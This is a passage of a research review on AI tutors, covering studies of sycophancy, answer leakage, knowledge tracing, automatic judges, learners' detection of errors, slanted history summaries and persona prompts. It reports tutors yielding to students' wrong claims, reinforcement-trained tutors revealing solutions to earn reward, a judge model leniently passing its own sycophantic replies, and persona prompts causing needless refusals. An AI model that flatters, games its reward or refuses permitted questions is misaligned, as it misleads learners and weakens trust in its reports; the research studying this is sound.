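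A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what the tutor says next. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested this with 75 short episodes from sessions in which students practised solving equations while a parent helped. The students used Lynnette, a conventional tutoring system that tracks every step. Three 2024 models received the details of each episode and suggested messages for the parent to send. The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, such as the student's wrong steps or the hints already shown, and measured whether the suggestions changed in meaning. If a model was using the student's mistakes, its suggestions should have changed when those mistakes were removed.

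With three models and five kinds of information, there were 15 tests. The only significant result was that Llama 3 70B's suggestions changed when the wrong steps were removed (p = 0.035), and this could easily be luck. If no model used any of the information and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 54%.

However, the method could also have missed real adaptation. It compared the change in a model's suggestions with the usual difference between suggestions picked at random from all the episodes, which involved different equations and situations. A model could have adjusted its advice to a particular mistake and still changed it less than that. The study gives some reason to doubt that these models adapted well, but it doesn't show that they ignored students' errors.

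### Giving away the answer

The other common failure is answer leakage. To provoke and measure it, Hazra and colleagues turned questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry into messages from students who wanted shortcuts or resisted thinking for themselves. They produced 3,135 single messages and 2,820 longer conversations in which the student gradually pushes the tutor towards bad teaching. They tested ten older open models and GPT-5-mini.

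When replying to single messages, even the more careful open models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, gave away the answer 14% to 16% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 38% of its chemistry replies. The models also hardly ever challenged the student to think further.

The paper's best-known result is that "pedagogical harm" rose from 17.7% with single messages to 77.8% in conversations. This is one of the study's 11 kinds of risk and covers trusting the tutor too much, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached to it, so the rise does not measure overall teaching quality. Across all 11 kinds, the average rise was about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Errors and distortions in content fell from 61% to 12%. The single messages and the conversations also used different prompts, so length may not explain all of the difference.

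Hazra and colleagues also write that every model exceeded 60% harm on at least five kinds of risk in single messages, but GPT-5-mini did so on only one to three, depending on the subject. Its rate for false or misleading content was 4% to 12%, but it failed on 66% to 73% of messages designed to test whether a tutor gets students to check their own work. A tutor can evidently be accurate and still do too much of the student's thinking. These figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts likely to cause trouble.

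Stronger models can also give away answers. In the mistake remediation study, GPT-5 often revealed the whole solution. Human raters slightly preferred a much smaller model trained for tutoring, choosing it in 54% of comparisons. Their most common complaint about GPT-5 was that it gave the final answer.

Better instructions can help a lot. Macina and colleagues trained a judge model to prefer questions and hints over solutions, then used it to compare models' replies with those of human teachers. GPT-4o won 50% of the comparisons with a short prompt to act as an experienced and caring teacher, and 82% with a longer prompt that listed good teaching behaviour. The longer prompt still helped in longer conversations, but GPT-4o won only 70% of those comparisons. Most of the other models gained little or nothing from the longer prompt. GPT-4o's wins show that its replies were closer to the guidance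 the judge was trained to prefer, not that it taught better than the teachers.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested what tutors do when a student disputes a correction. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth.

The researchers had language models write and check 360 misconceptions in six subjects, and used 252 of them for the main test. In each conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back and the tutor replies again. Only the tutor's last reply is scored. A gentle or cautious correction passes, while a reply that endorses the misconception or makes the correction substantially unclear fails. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models, each failed about 14% of the time, but under different kinds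 of pressure.

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeals to feelings, such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced ideas that don't apply, such as relativity in a basic mechanics question | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Both models failed much more often than their averages in some cases. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the time when economics students appealed to its feelings, and Claude failed 30% of the time when chemistry students used misplaced jargon. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2, but Claude was most easily misled by jargon when the student sounded unsure.

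The true failure rate may be higher than 14%. Two language models judged the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were failures. If the same proportion holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. However, the researchers' paper argues that sycophancy is a serious risk, and this view may have influenced how they judged borderline cases.

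The researchers didn't score the tutors' first replies, so the study can't show how many of the failures were caused by the pressure and how many would have happened anyway. The students were also scripted, but a real student who has copied something down wrongly may well say "my notes say I'm right", and that student particularly needs a tutor that won't give in.

### Keeping track of what a student knows

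A tutor that helps a student for several weeks also needs to track which skills the student has mastered. Conventional tutoring systems often use knowledge tracing, which updates an estimate of the student's mastery after every answer.

The classic version uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the software thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a student has mastered adding fractions. A student who has mastered it still gets a question wrong with probability 0.1, called the slip rate. A student who hasn't mastered it gets it right with probability 0.2, called the guess rate, and so gets it wrong with probability 0.8. If the student now answers wrongly, the new estimate is

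(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

The numerator is the chance that the student has mastered the skill and slipped, and the denominator is the total chance of a wrong answer. A right answer would instead have raised the estimate to about 0.82. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after the wrong answer would be in the wrong direction, and a tutor relying on that estimate might move on to harder problems when the student needed help.

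Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing, which replaces these fixed rates with a neural network trained on students' answer records. They had each system predict whether a student would get the next question right, using records from the homework platform ASSISTments. They tested Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, both as released and after further training on the same records.

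| System | AUC | Estimates that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B with further training | 0.77 | 45% |

AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Without further training, Llama greatly overestimated how often students would answer correctly and predicted only about 20% of the wrong answers. Its estimates of mastery moved in the wrong direction about half the time. The extra training took 198 hours on powerful hardware, while deep knowledge tracing trained in under a minute.

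Deep knowledge tracing clearly made better predictions, but its estimates also moved the wrong way 41% of the time, which weakens the paper's description of them as stable and coherent. Some of these movements may not be errors, because Bayesian knowledge tracing usually allows for the chance that students learn from each attempt. If the mastery estimate starts at 0.05 and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of teaching the skill, the estimate rises to about 0.11 even after a wrong answer. The researchers would have counted that rise as a move in the wrong direction.

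The language model in the comparison also had little information. It received question numbers, skill names and whether each answer was right, but not the questions or the student's working, where a language model should have an advantage. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, given richer text, predicted the next answer as well as deep knowledge tracing did. They recommend using a knowledge tracing system to estimate what the student knows and a language model to write the explanations. That seems sensible for a long series of practice questions, but their results provide little evidence about whether a current model can diagnose a mistake from a page of working.

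### Training a model to teach

Developers can try to fix these problems by training a model on tutoring, but this can improve one ability while weakening another. MathTutorBench tested a version of SocraticLM built from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialised in solving mathematics problems, so comparing the two models shows what the tutoring training changed.

| Ability | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SocraticLM |
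|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 88% | 73% |
| Tells wrong solutions from right ones (F1) | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Names the first wrong step | 47% | 39% |
| Trained judge prefers its reply to a teacher's | 6% | 39% |

SocraticLM's replies looked much more like teaching, but it became worse at finding the mistakes it was supposed to ask about. A model can avoid this trade-off, since LearnLM solved 94% of the problems and the judge preferred its replies to a teacher's 64% of the time.

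Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model talks to simulated students and receives a reward for good results. If the reward depends on whether the student solves the current problem, the model can earn it most easily by revealing the solution. Adak and colleagues report that David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found in 2025 that putting more weight on immediate success led the tutor to give away more answers, while stricter teaching requirements meant that fewer simulated students finished the problem. A low success rate during practice can therefore mean that the tutor is leaving students some work to do, or that it isn't helping them.

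According to Adak and colleagues, a 2024 study by Shashank Sonkar and colleagues found that training a model on tutoring conversations reduced its factual accuracy, reasoning and common sense. This may be because such conversations contain many wrong statements from students and few complete solutions from tutors.

The mistake remediation study found the opposite on a narrower measure. The researchers first trained models to imitate tutors' replies, then showed them pairs of replies in which one was deliberately worse, for example because it gave away the answer or missed the mistake. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies with no false statements rose from 14% before training to 48% afterwards, and to 60% when the model was also given the correct solution and whether the student was right. Many of the remaining errors were miscopied numbers, so the researchers added 20,000 pairs in which the worse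 reply had altered numbers, which raised the share to 70%.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 study, because a model can become more careful with the numbers it is given while losing some general knowledge. GPT-5 wrote many of the good examples and also judged the results, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The second stage of training didn't always help. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 84% to 67%.

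### How far automatic judges agree with people

Many of the results above depend on one model marking another's responses. This makes testing cheap, but the results are useful only if the marks are similar to those that people who know how to teach would give.

Macina and colleagues made the most direct comparison with teachers. They took 482 cases in which an expert teacher had improved a novice's reply and measured how often automatic judges chose the expert's version. General language models given instructions on what to look for chose it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small judge the researchers trained for this task chose it 84% of the time.

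More than 50 teams entered the BEA shared task, a competition to build such judges. For each of four qualities, their systems had to predict whether people had labelled a reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

| Quality of the tutor's reply | Best F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies that there is a mistake | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
| Shows where the mistake is | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
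| Gives useful guidance | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |
| Makes the next step clear | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |

F1 here is an average over the three labels, so a judge can't score well just by getting the most common one right. The scores measure the judges, not the tutors. They suggest that software is fairly good at checking whether a tutor noticed a mistake but much worse at recognising helpful guidance.

Models can be especially unreliable when they judge their own work. In the sycophancy study, GPT-5.2 judged its own tutoring replies and passed all 322 in which it had given in to the student. It also passed 200 of 210 such replies from Claude, so the main problem was probably general leniency. In the mistake remediation study, GPT-5 rated 76% of its own replies as leaving the student with a clear next step, while LoMTL rated 20% of them that way.

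People don't fully agree with each other either, which limits how well any judge can do. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The BEA organisers reached about 0.65 among themselves. In the mistake remediation study, kappa was 0.55 among the human raters, 0.52 between people and LoMTL, and 0.44 between people and GPT-5. LoMTL therefore agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed with one another. However, the raters were language-technology students and professors, and schoolteachers might have judged the replies differently.

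*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) includes an example of annotators disagreeing about two tutor replies. A student had made a mistake about the speed needed to finish a journey on time. One reply asked whether driving at 60 mph for the whole trip would fit the time limit. The other pointed out that only one hour was left after the first 30 minutes and linked this to the speed required. Three of the four annotators preferred the question because it left more of the reasoning to the student. The fourth preferred the direct reply, which might well be better for a student who is tired or completely stuck. Researchers would have to try both replies with students to find out which teaches more.

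## Experiments on whether learners notice wrong or slanted explanations

The people who marked tutors' replies in the studies above knew the right answers, but students who ask a tutor for help usually don't. Researchers have therefore also given learners chatbots and written solutions with known mistakes to see how many of the mistakes they notice. Most participants were university students or other adults.

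### How many errors learners catch

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the subject. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could check replies against an online textbook or the web and earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each reply. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it.

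Two other studies used mistakes that models had made on their own. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia, nearly all aged 18, eight mathematics puzzles written for grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle came with a solution by GPT-4o, and four of the solutions were wrong in ways a careful reader could detect. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) showed 38 university students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong.

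| Study | What learners had to do | Errors missed | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learn statistics and report any problems | about 85% not reported | not applicable |
| Puppart and Aru | Solve puzzles, using ChatGPT's answer or not | 52% | 28% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Say whether each solution was correct | 8% | 21% |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Deutsch and Oca's students had taken courses in the subject and were asked in the survey to judge every solution. Li and colleagues' participants were learning something new and had to become suspicious on their own, which is much closer to how students use a tutor.

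Students can also reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students rejected 69 of the 144 wrong ChatGPT recommendations they saw, then chose from the four remaining options. They chose correctly 22 times, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. Overall, they answered correctly only 15% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong.

A tutor that gives wrong advice can also make students more confident. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 university students answered a difficult question about databases, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. The researchers hadn't planned any errors, but the tutor often gave poor advice. After students used it, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Bo and colleagues suspect that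 the tutor tended to agree when students asked whether a particular option was correct.

### What learners take away from a wrong explanation

According to the press release, participants in Li and colleagues' study who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Participants could use the chatbot while solving these problems, so some may have copied its mistakes. The figures don't show what they would have remembered in a later test.

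Experiments that tested people after practice found less harm. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants practised high-school-level problems and then solved similar ones without help. Those who had seen incorrect explanations from a language model learned more than those who had seen only the correct answers, but less than those who had seen correct explanations.

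In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the others received feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved more than the group with no feedback, but the group whose feedback was wrong half the time didn't improve significantly more.

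Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the constant errors and thought harder. This fits the extra time and confusion the researchers recorded in that group. However, the tests before and after practice used identical questions, so the gains may be weak evidence of how learners would do on new problems. Constant errors are also easier to notice than one wrong reply in fifty, which is closer to what a student would meet today.

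The type of error probably matters too. A student can still learn the method from an explanation of percentages that contains a multiplication slip, but a false account of what a correlation means will affect every later answer that depends on it. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* draws a similar distinction between errors that are easy to spot, such as marking €0.30 wrong because the expected answer was 30 cents, and convincing but false explanations of a concept. It predicts that the false explanations will do more lasting damage, but it didn't test this on students.

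Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested the effect of an AI giving correct answers with incorrect explanations. In an online study, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. They had either no help, an AI's answers alone, or its answers with correct or incorrect explanations. People who had received incorrect explanations with correct answers later did worse on their own and reasoned less well about the styles.

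### Prior knowledge, fluent wording and warnings

People who know more about a subject generally catch more errors. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners with higher starting scores were better at recognising wrong feedback, although these scores didn't change how the feedback affected their learning. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming, and were more confident in their ability, were better at telling misleading AI recommendations from helpful ones. The study didn't randomly assign knowledge or confidence, so more careful students may simply have had more of both.

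Interviews in Li and colleagues' study suggest why learners who know little about a topic miss errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner often knows too little to notice a conflict. An answer can also be true but incomplete. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students with limited knowledge struggled to tell complete answers from early ChatGPT replies that left out the key idea. Li suggests keeping chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic and using them for later revision.

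Fluent wording seems to make the problem worse. Stevens News quotes Li as saying that chatbots' eloquence and confidence make them seem competent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then changed the chatbot's wording in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed.

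A warning attached to every reply doesn't tell the student which reply is wrong. Bo and colleagues had their tutor end each message with a reminder to check it. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference is promising but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Puppart and Aru tried a longer warning. A randomly chosen half of their students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, while the others read only a short introduction.

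| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted correct recommendations | 81% | 63% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. With 36 students, the difference in the first row is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The text may have helped with wrong answers, but students seem to have become more suspicious of all the answers, and there is no sign that they got better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

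This matters more when errors are rare. Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and students accept them at the rates in the table. On average, the full text would lead students to reject about 17 more correct answers but less than 0.5 more wrong ones. Students would probably trust a tutor more if it was usually right, so the actual numbers would differ, but general suspicion would still make them reject many correct answers to avoid a few errors.

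The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Paying people to be careful raised accuracy with the model to 16%, still below the 27% without it.

### How university students say they spot fabrications

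Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify fabrications and sorted the 96 usable comments into themes. Slightly more than half of the comments described judging the reply itself, and 46% described checking it.

The most common warning sign was a reply that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Others were replies that were too long or too general, gave no sources, or agreed with everything the student said. These signs will help students catch some errors, but only if they have a reasonable idea of what a good answer looks like. Students would also miss errors in the clear, plausible replies that caused trouble in the experiments.

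Of the comments about checking, 70% mentioned something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. The other 30% mentioned going back to the same model, for example to ask the question again, request a source or ask how confident it was. Models often repeat their mistakes, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is correct.

Some students also wrongly thought that the model looks up answers in a database and invents something when the search fails. A student who believes this might reasonably trust the model on any well-known topic, and so overlook common misconceptions it has learned from its training text.

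These are students' descriptions of what they do, and the survey didn't test whether they do it or whether it works. Deutsch and Oca give some reason for doubt. Students who were more confident that they could detect fabrications scored slightly worse at judging the four solutions, though this could be chance (p = 0.066). Those who used AI more often also scored worse, and that correlation was significant. The paper describes this as worse detection of hallucinations, but rejecting a correct solution also lowered the score, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were of that kind. So frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

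### Trust after a tutor's error

Students who do notice errors may stop using a tutor that is still mostly helpful. In their comments after the database assignment, 46% of the students in Bo and colleagues' study expressed disappointment and 42% were positive. Inaccurate and inconsistent answers were a major complaint. One student described the tutor correcting itself and wrote, "im not sure what to believe". Correcting an error is better than leaving it in place, but this student had no way of knowing which version was right.

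Raising expectations seems to have made the disappointment worse. Some students had read a description of the tutor's goals and restrictions before using it, and this initially made them rate it as more helpful. After use, their ratings fell by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 for students who had read an unrelated text.

Many students also trusted the tutor because their instructor approved of it, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility. A teacher's recommendation could therefore make students less likely to check a tutor's answers, which is the effect Common Sense Media feared Khan Academy's reputation would have. Bo and colleagues surveyed students only once after they had used the tutor, so the study can't show whether trust recovers after a series of good answers.

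### History summaries that are accurate but slanted

An explanation can also mislead without saying anything false. Two papers by the same group of sociologists and statisticians examined this using history summaries. All participants were American adults.

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) first tested what readers remember. In one experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a text adapted from an expert blog post. A second experiment compared GPT-4o summaries with edited Wikipedia articles. In it, about 1,900 people read about the strike and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

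In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly, by 0.48 standard deviations. That is enough to move a reader from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored as more readable, which may explain why their readers did better.

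The first experiment favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers gave it the quiz questions and answers before it wrote the summary. The second was fairer, since the researchers chose questions that people could answer whichever text they read. In both, people took the quiz straight after reading, so the results don't show that they would still know more a month later. The researchers also made sure that the AI summaries contained the right facts, which a student asking a chatbot can't do.

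Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied opinions instead of recall in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. The events, the four kinds of text and the sample of 1,912 match those in the second recall experiment, so the two papers probably describe the same readers. GPT-4o wrote one summary of each event with no requested slant, one from a liberal perspective and one from a conservative perspective. For the slanted versions, the researchers gave the model survey answers typical of each political view. After reading, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

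| Text | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate to a somewhat liberal stance, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. The evidence is strongest for the liberal version, which had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The version with no requested slant had no significant effect within any of the three groups, so its overall effect is less certain. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral either, and the comparison can't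 show which text was more balanced.

A fact check would miss this effect because it tests sentences one at a time. One summary of the Seattle strike could begin by saying that 65,000 workers from many industries joined the first general strike in the United States, and another by saying that the strike ended without success in less than a week. Both are accurate, so every sentence would pass. The slant comes from which facts the writer includes, which come first and how the writer describes the people involved. To find it, a reader has to compare the summary with another account and look for what is missing.

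In the recall experiment, readers of the slanted AI summaries also scored higher than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other two. A teacher who saw such scores on a factual quiz would have no reason to suspect that the text had influenced the students' opinions.

### What is known about school students

The adult findings probably apply to school students where they depend on being new to a subject. Students are nearly always beginners, so they should find it at least as hard as Li and colleagues' participants to notice a false claim about an unfamiliar topic. The exact rates are much less likely to apply, because students have a teacher and classmates who may catch a mistake, but they may also be less practised at checking sources. The framing effect could be larger in students who have not yet formed political views,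 or smaller in those who pay little attention to the text.

Puppart and Aru's experiment is the most direct evidence on how older students handle wrong answers, but it covers only 36 volunteers at the very top of the age range. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15, who solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The study therefore tested whether students notice an inadequate answer rather than a false one.

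Two days earlier, some classes had attended a two-hour workshop where students practised judging replies and revising prompts on other topics. Students who had attended accepted the poor prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had not. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. They also scored modestly higher on the final answers.

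These results are more encouraging than those from Puppart and Aru's short text, perhaps because the students practised instead of only reading. But whole classes joined the workshop according to their timetables, and 27 students who attended it missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also can't show whether the new habits lasted longer than two days.

Evidence on what school students learn from a chatbot's errors is weaker still. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) summarises a Taiwanese study of 153 high-school students in a six-week programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks did worse on a programming test than those who didn't. The Taiwanese researchers blamed errors, unclear explanations and overreliance, but the comparison can't separate their effects. None of these school studies planted known errors in a tutor's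 explanations and later tested students on the same material.

Younger and older students may also differ in what they think makes a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 children aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots, using software that secretly inserted errors when a child's instructions were vague. Children aged 10 to 13 set their chatbots to sound more confident, while those aged 14 to 18 made theirs more open about their limits. The two groups attended different courses, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

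A child could choose a confident setting without confusing confidence with accuracy. One of the younger students deliberately turned up the confidence of a chatbot built to give wrong answers, but chose a medium setting for a study helper so that it would accept corrections. Another student, who had also built a chatbot to give wrong answers, called it "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. A teacher who asks students whether they trust their tutor may therefore learn little about whether they think its answers are true.

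## What playing a character does to a model's accuracy

A tutor that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 should say some things now known to be false, because Darwin and his contemporaries believed them. A teacher who marked its replies against a modern textbook would count these statements as errors, even though they fit the character. Researchers have therefore needed other ways to test such personas, and have mostly questioned the models without involving students.

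### How developers set up a persona

The simplest way to make a model play a character is with a system prompt. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a prompt that placed Darwin in Victorian England in about 1882 and described him as a modest, careful naturalist. They limited his knowledge to subjects such as natural selection and geology, and ruled out genetics, DNA and all science after 1882. They also instructed the model never to break character or mention that it was an AI.

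The study compared this with three other methods:

- Examples: the researchers put up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life at the start of the conversation, without naming the figure.
- Training on dialogue: they trained the model further on 300 in-character replies per figure, which another model had written.
- Character training: they wrote a short description of the figure's voice and worldview and trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it over its own ordinary replies. They then trained it on passages in which the character describes itself.

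With only a prompt to play a historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from 2024, always answered as the figure when asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. With 32 examples, it did so about half the time, and much more often for famous figures than for obscure ones. The prompt worked less well on open questions, such as what the figure would do as ruler of the world. A judge model gave those replies an average of 59 out of 100 for how fully they were in character, compared with 87 after training on dialogue. A simulated Darwin can therefore give his name and birthplace correctly but still answer open questions much as an ordinary chatbot would.

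Some developers train a separate model for each historical figure. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach in a project called Character-LLM. A teacher can write a system prompt in a few minutes but can't easily train a model, so most simulated figures used in class probably depend on prompts.

### Three kinds of false statement

Suppose a student questions a simulated Darwin, who is speaking in 1882, and gets these three replies.

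| Kind of statement | What the simulated Darwin says | True today? | Could Darwin have said it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed claim | "Light travels through a substance called the aether" | No | Yes, this was standard physics |
| Anachronism | "DNA carries inherited traits from parent to child" | Yes | No, biologists established this in the 20th century |
| Fabrication | "I sailed on the *Beagle* twice" | No | No, he sailed on it once |

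An ordinary fact-checker reviewing a simulated Darwin would flag a statement about the aether, which fits the role, and pass one about DNA, which doesn't. A student who hears about the aether may come away believing it is real physics, while one who hears about DNA learns some true biology but a false history of it.

Fabrications are wrong on both counts and can be very hard to notice. Sturgeon and colleagues print a training reply in which Darwin recalls the smell of the Brazilian forest, which he says he first encountered at "two-and-twenty". The real Darwin had turned 23 about two weeks before the *Beagle* reached the Brazilian mainland in February 1832. The memory of the smell may be invented too, but that would be much harder to check than his age.

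Role-play probably encourages this kind of error. Students ask a character about feelings, friends and ordinary days, and few documents cover such details even for famous people. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts implies that a model will often guess about them. A prompt that forbids the model to break character also makes it harder for it to say that nobody knows.

### Expert and low-knowledge personas

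Developers often tell a model that it is an expert, hoping it will answer like one. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They gave six models from OpenAI and Google 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 difficult questions in engineering, law and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts described a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law. Others described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

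Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On the science questions, no expert persona significantly improved any model. On the other set, five expert personas helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineering expert raising its score by about 9 percentage points, but none helped the other five models. Low-knowledge personas often reduced accuracy, and all three did so for o4-mini on the science questions. In one exception, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by about 10 points. With so many comparisons, a few odd results are likely, and Basil and colleagues treat this one as a quirk of the model.

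A persona can also make a model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in about 42% of runs, usually because the persona lacked the relevant expertise. A simulated Darwin could decline a question about population growth, even though the real Darwin drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on the subject.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The personas improved tone and format on writing tasks, so a model could sound more like an expert while getting more answers wrong.

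One of their examples is close to school level. Two dice give a total of at least 3 unless both show 1, so the probability is 35/36. Mistral-7B, a small model, got this right without a persona. When told to act as a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3. This is a single reply from a weak model, and personas didn't reduce accuracy in every case. Two models trained to reason step by step did better overall on a test of open-ended tasks with almost any persona, including irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues think the extra text in the prompt may explain the improvement.

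A simulated Darwin is partly an expert persona and partly a low-knowledge one, since he knows a great deal about barnacles and nothing about genes. Some loss of accuracy is therefore part of the role, and a model that can't explain DNA while playing Darwin is following its instructions. The risk is that playing someone ignorant of genetics also causes the model to make mistakes about barnacles. The results from low-knowledge personas make this plausible, but Basil and colleagues didn't test personas whose knowledge stops at a certain date. They also didn't test school questions, which are much easier for current models, so a persona may affect accuracy less there.

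### A researcher persona and a wrong date

There is a little evidence on school history. In *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, Werner (2026) asked four AI set-ups five questions from a Polish textbook for grades 5 to 8, including whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "Great" and what central planning did under Stalin. Two set-ups could draw on the textbook. One was NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages from documents, and the other was an agent, which can also plan its own steps. The remaining two were ChatGPT with default settings and ChatGPT told to think like an analytical researcher.

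| Set-up | Words in all five answers | Average words per sentence | Werner's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, default | 1,959 | 12 | Clear and usually accurate, but obvious |
| ChatGPT as researcher | 3,323 | 17 | Argued in most depth |
| NotebookLM with textbook | 2,505 | 20 | Rich, essay-like, with a serious error |
| Agent with textbook | 2,139 | 17 | Kept most consistently to the school task |

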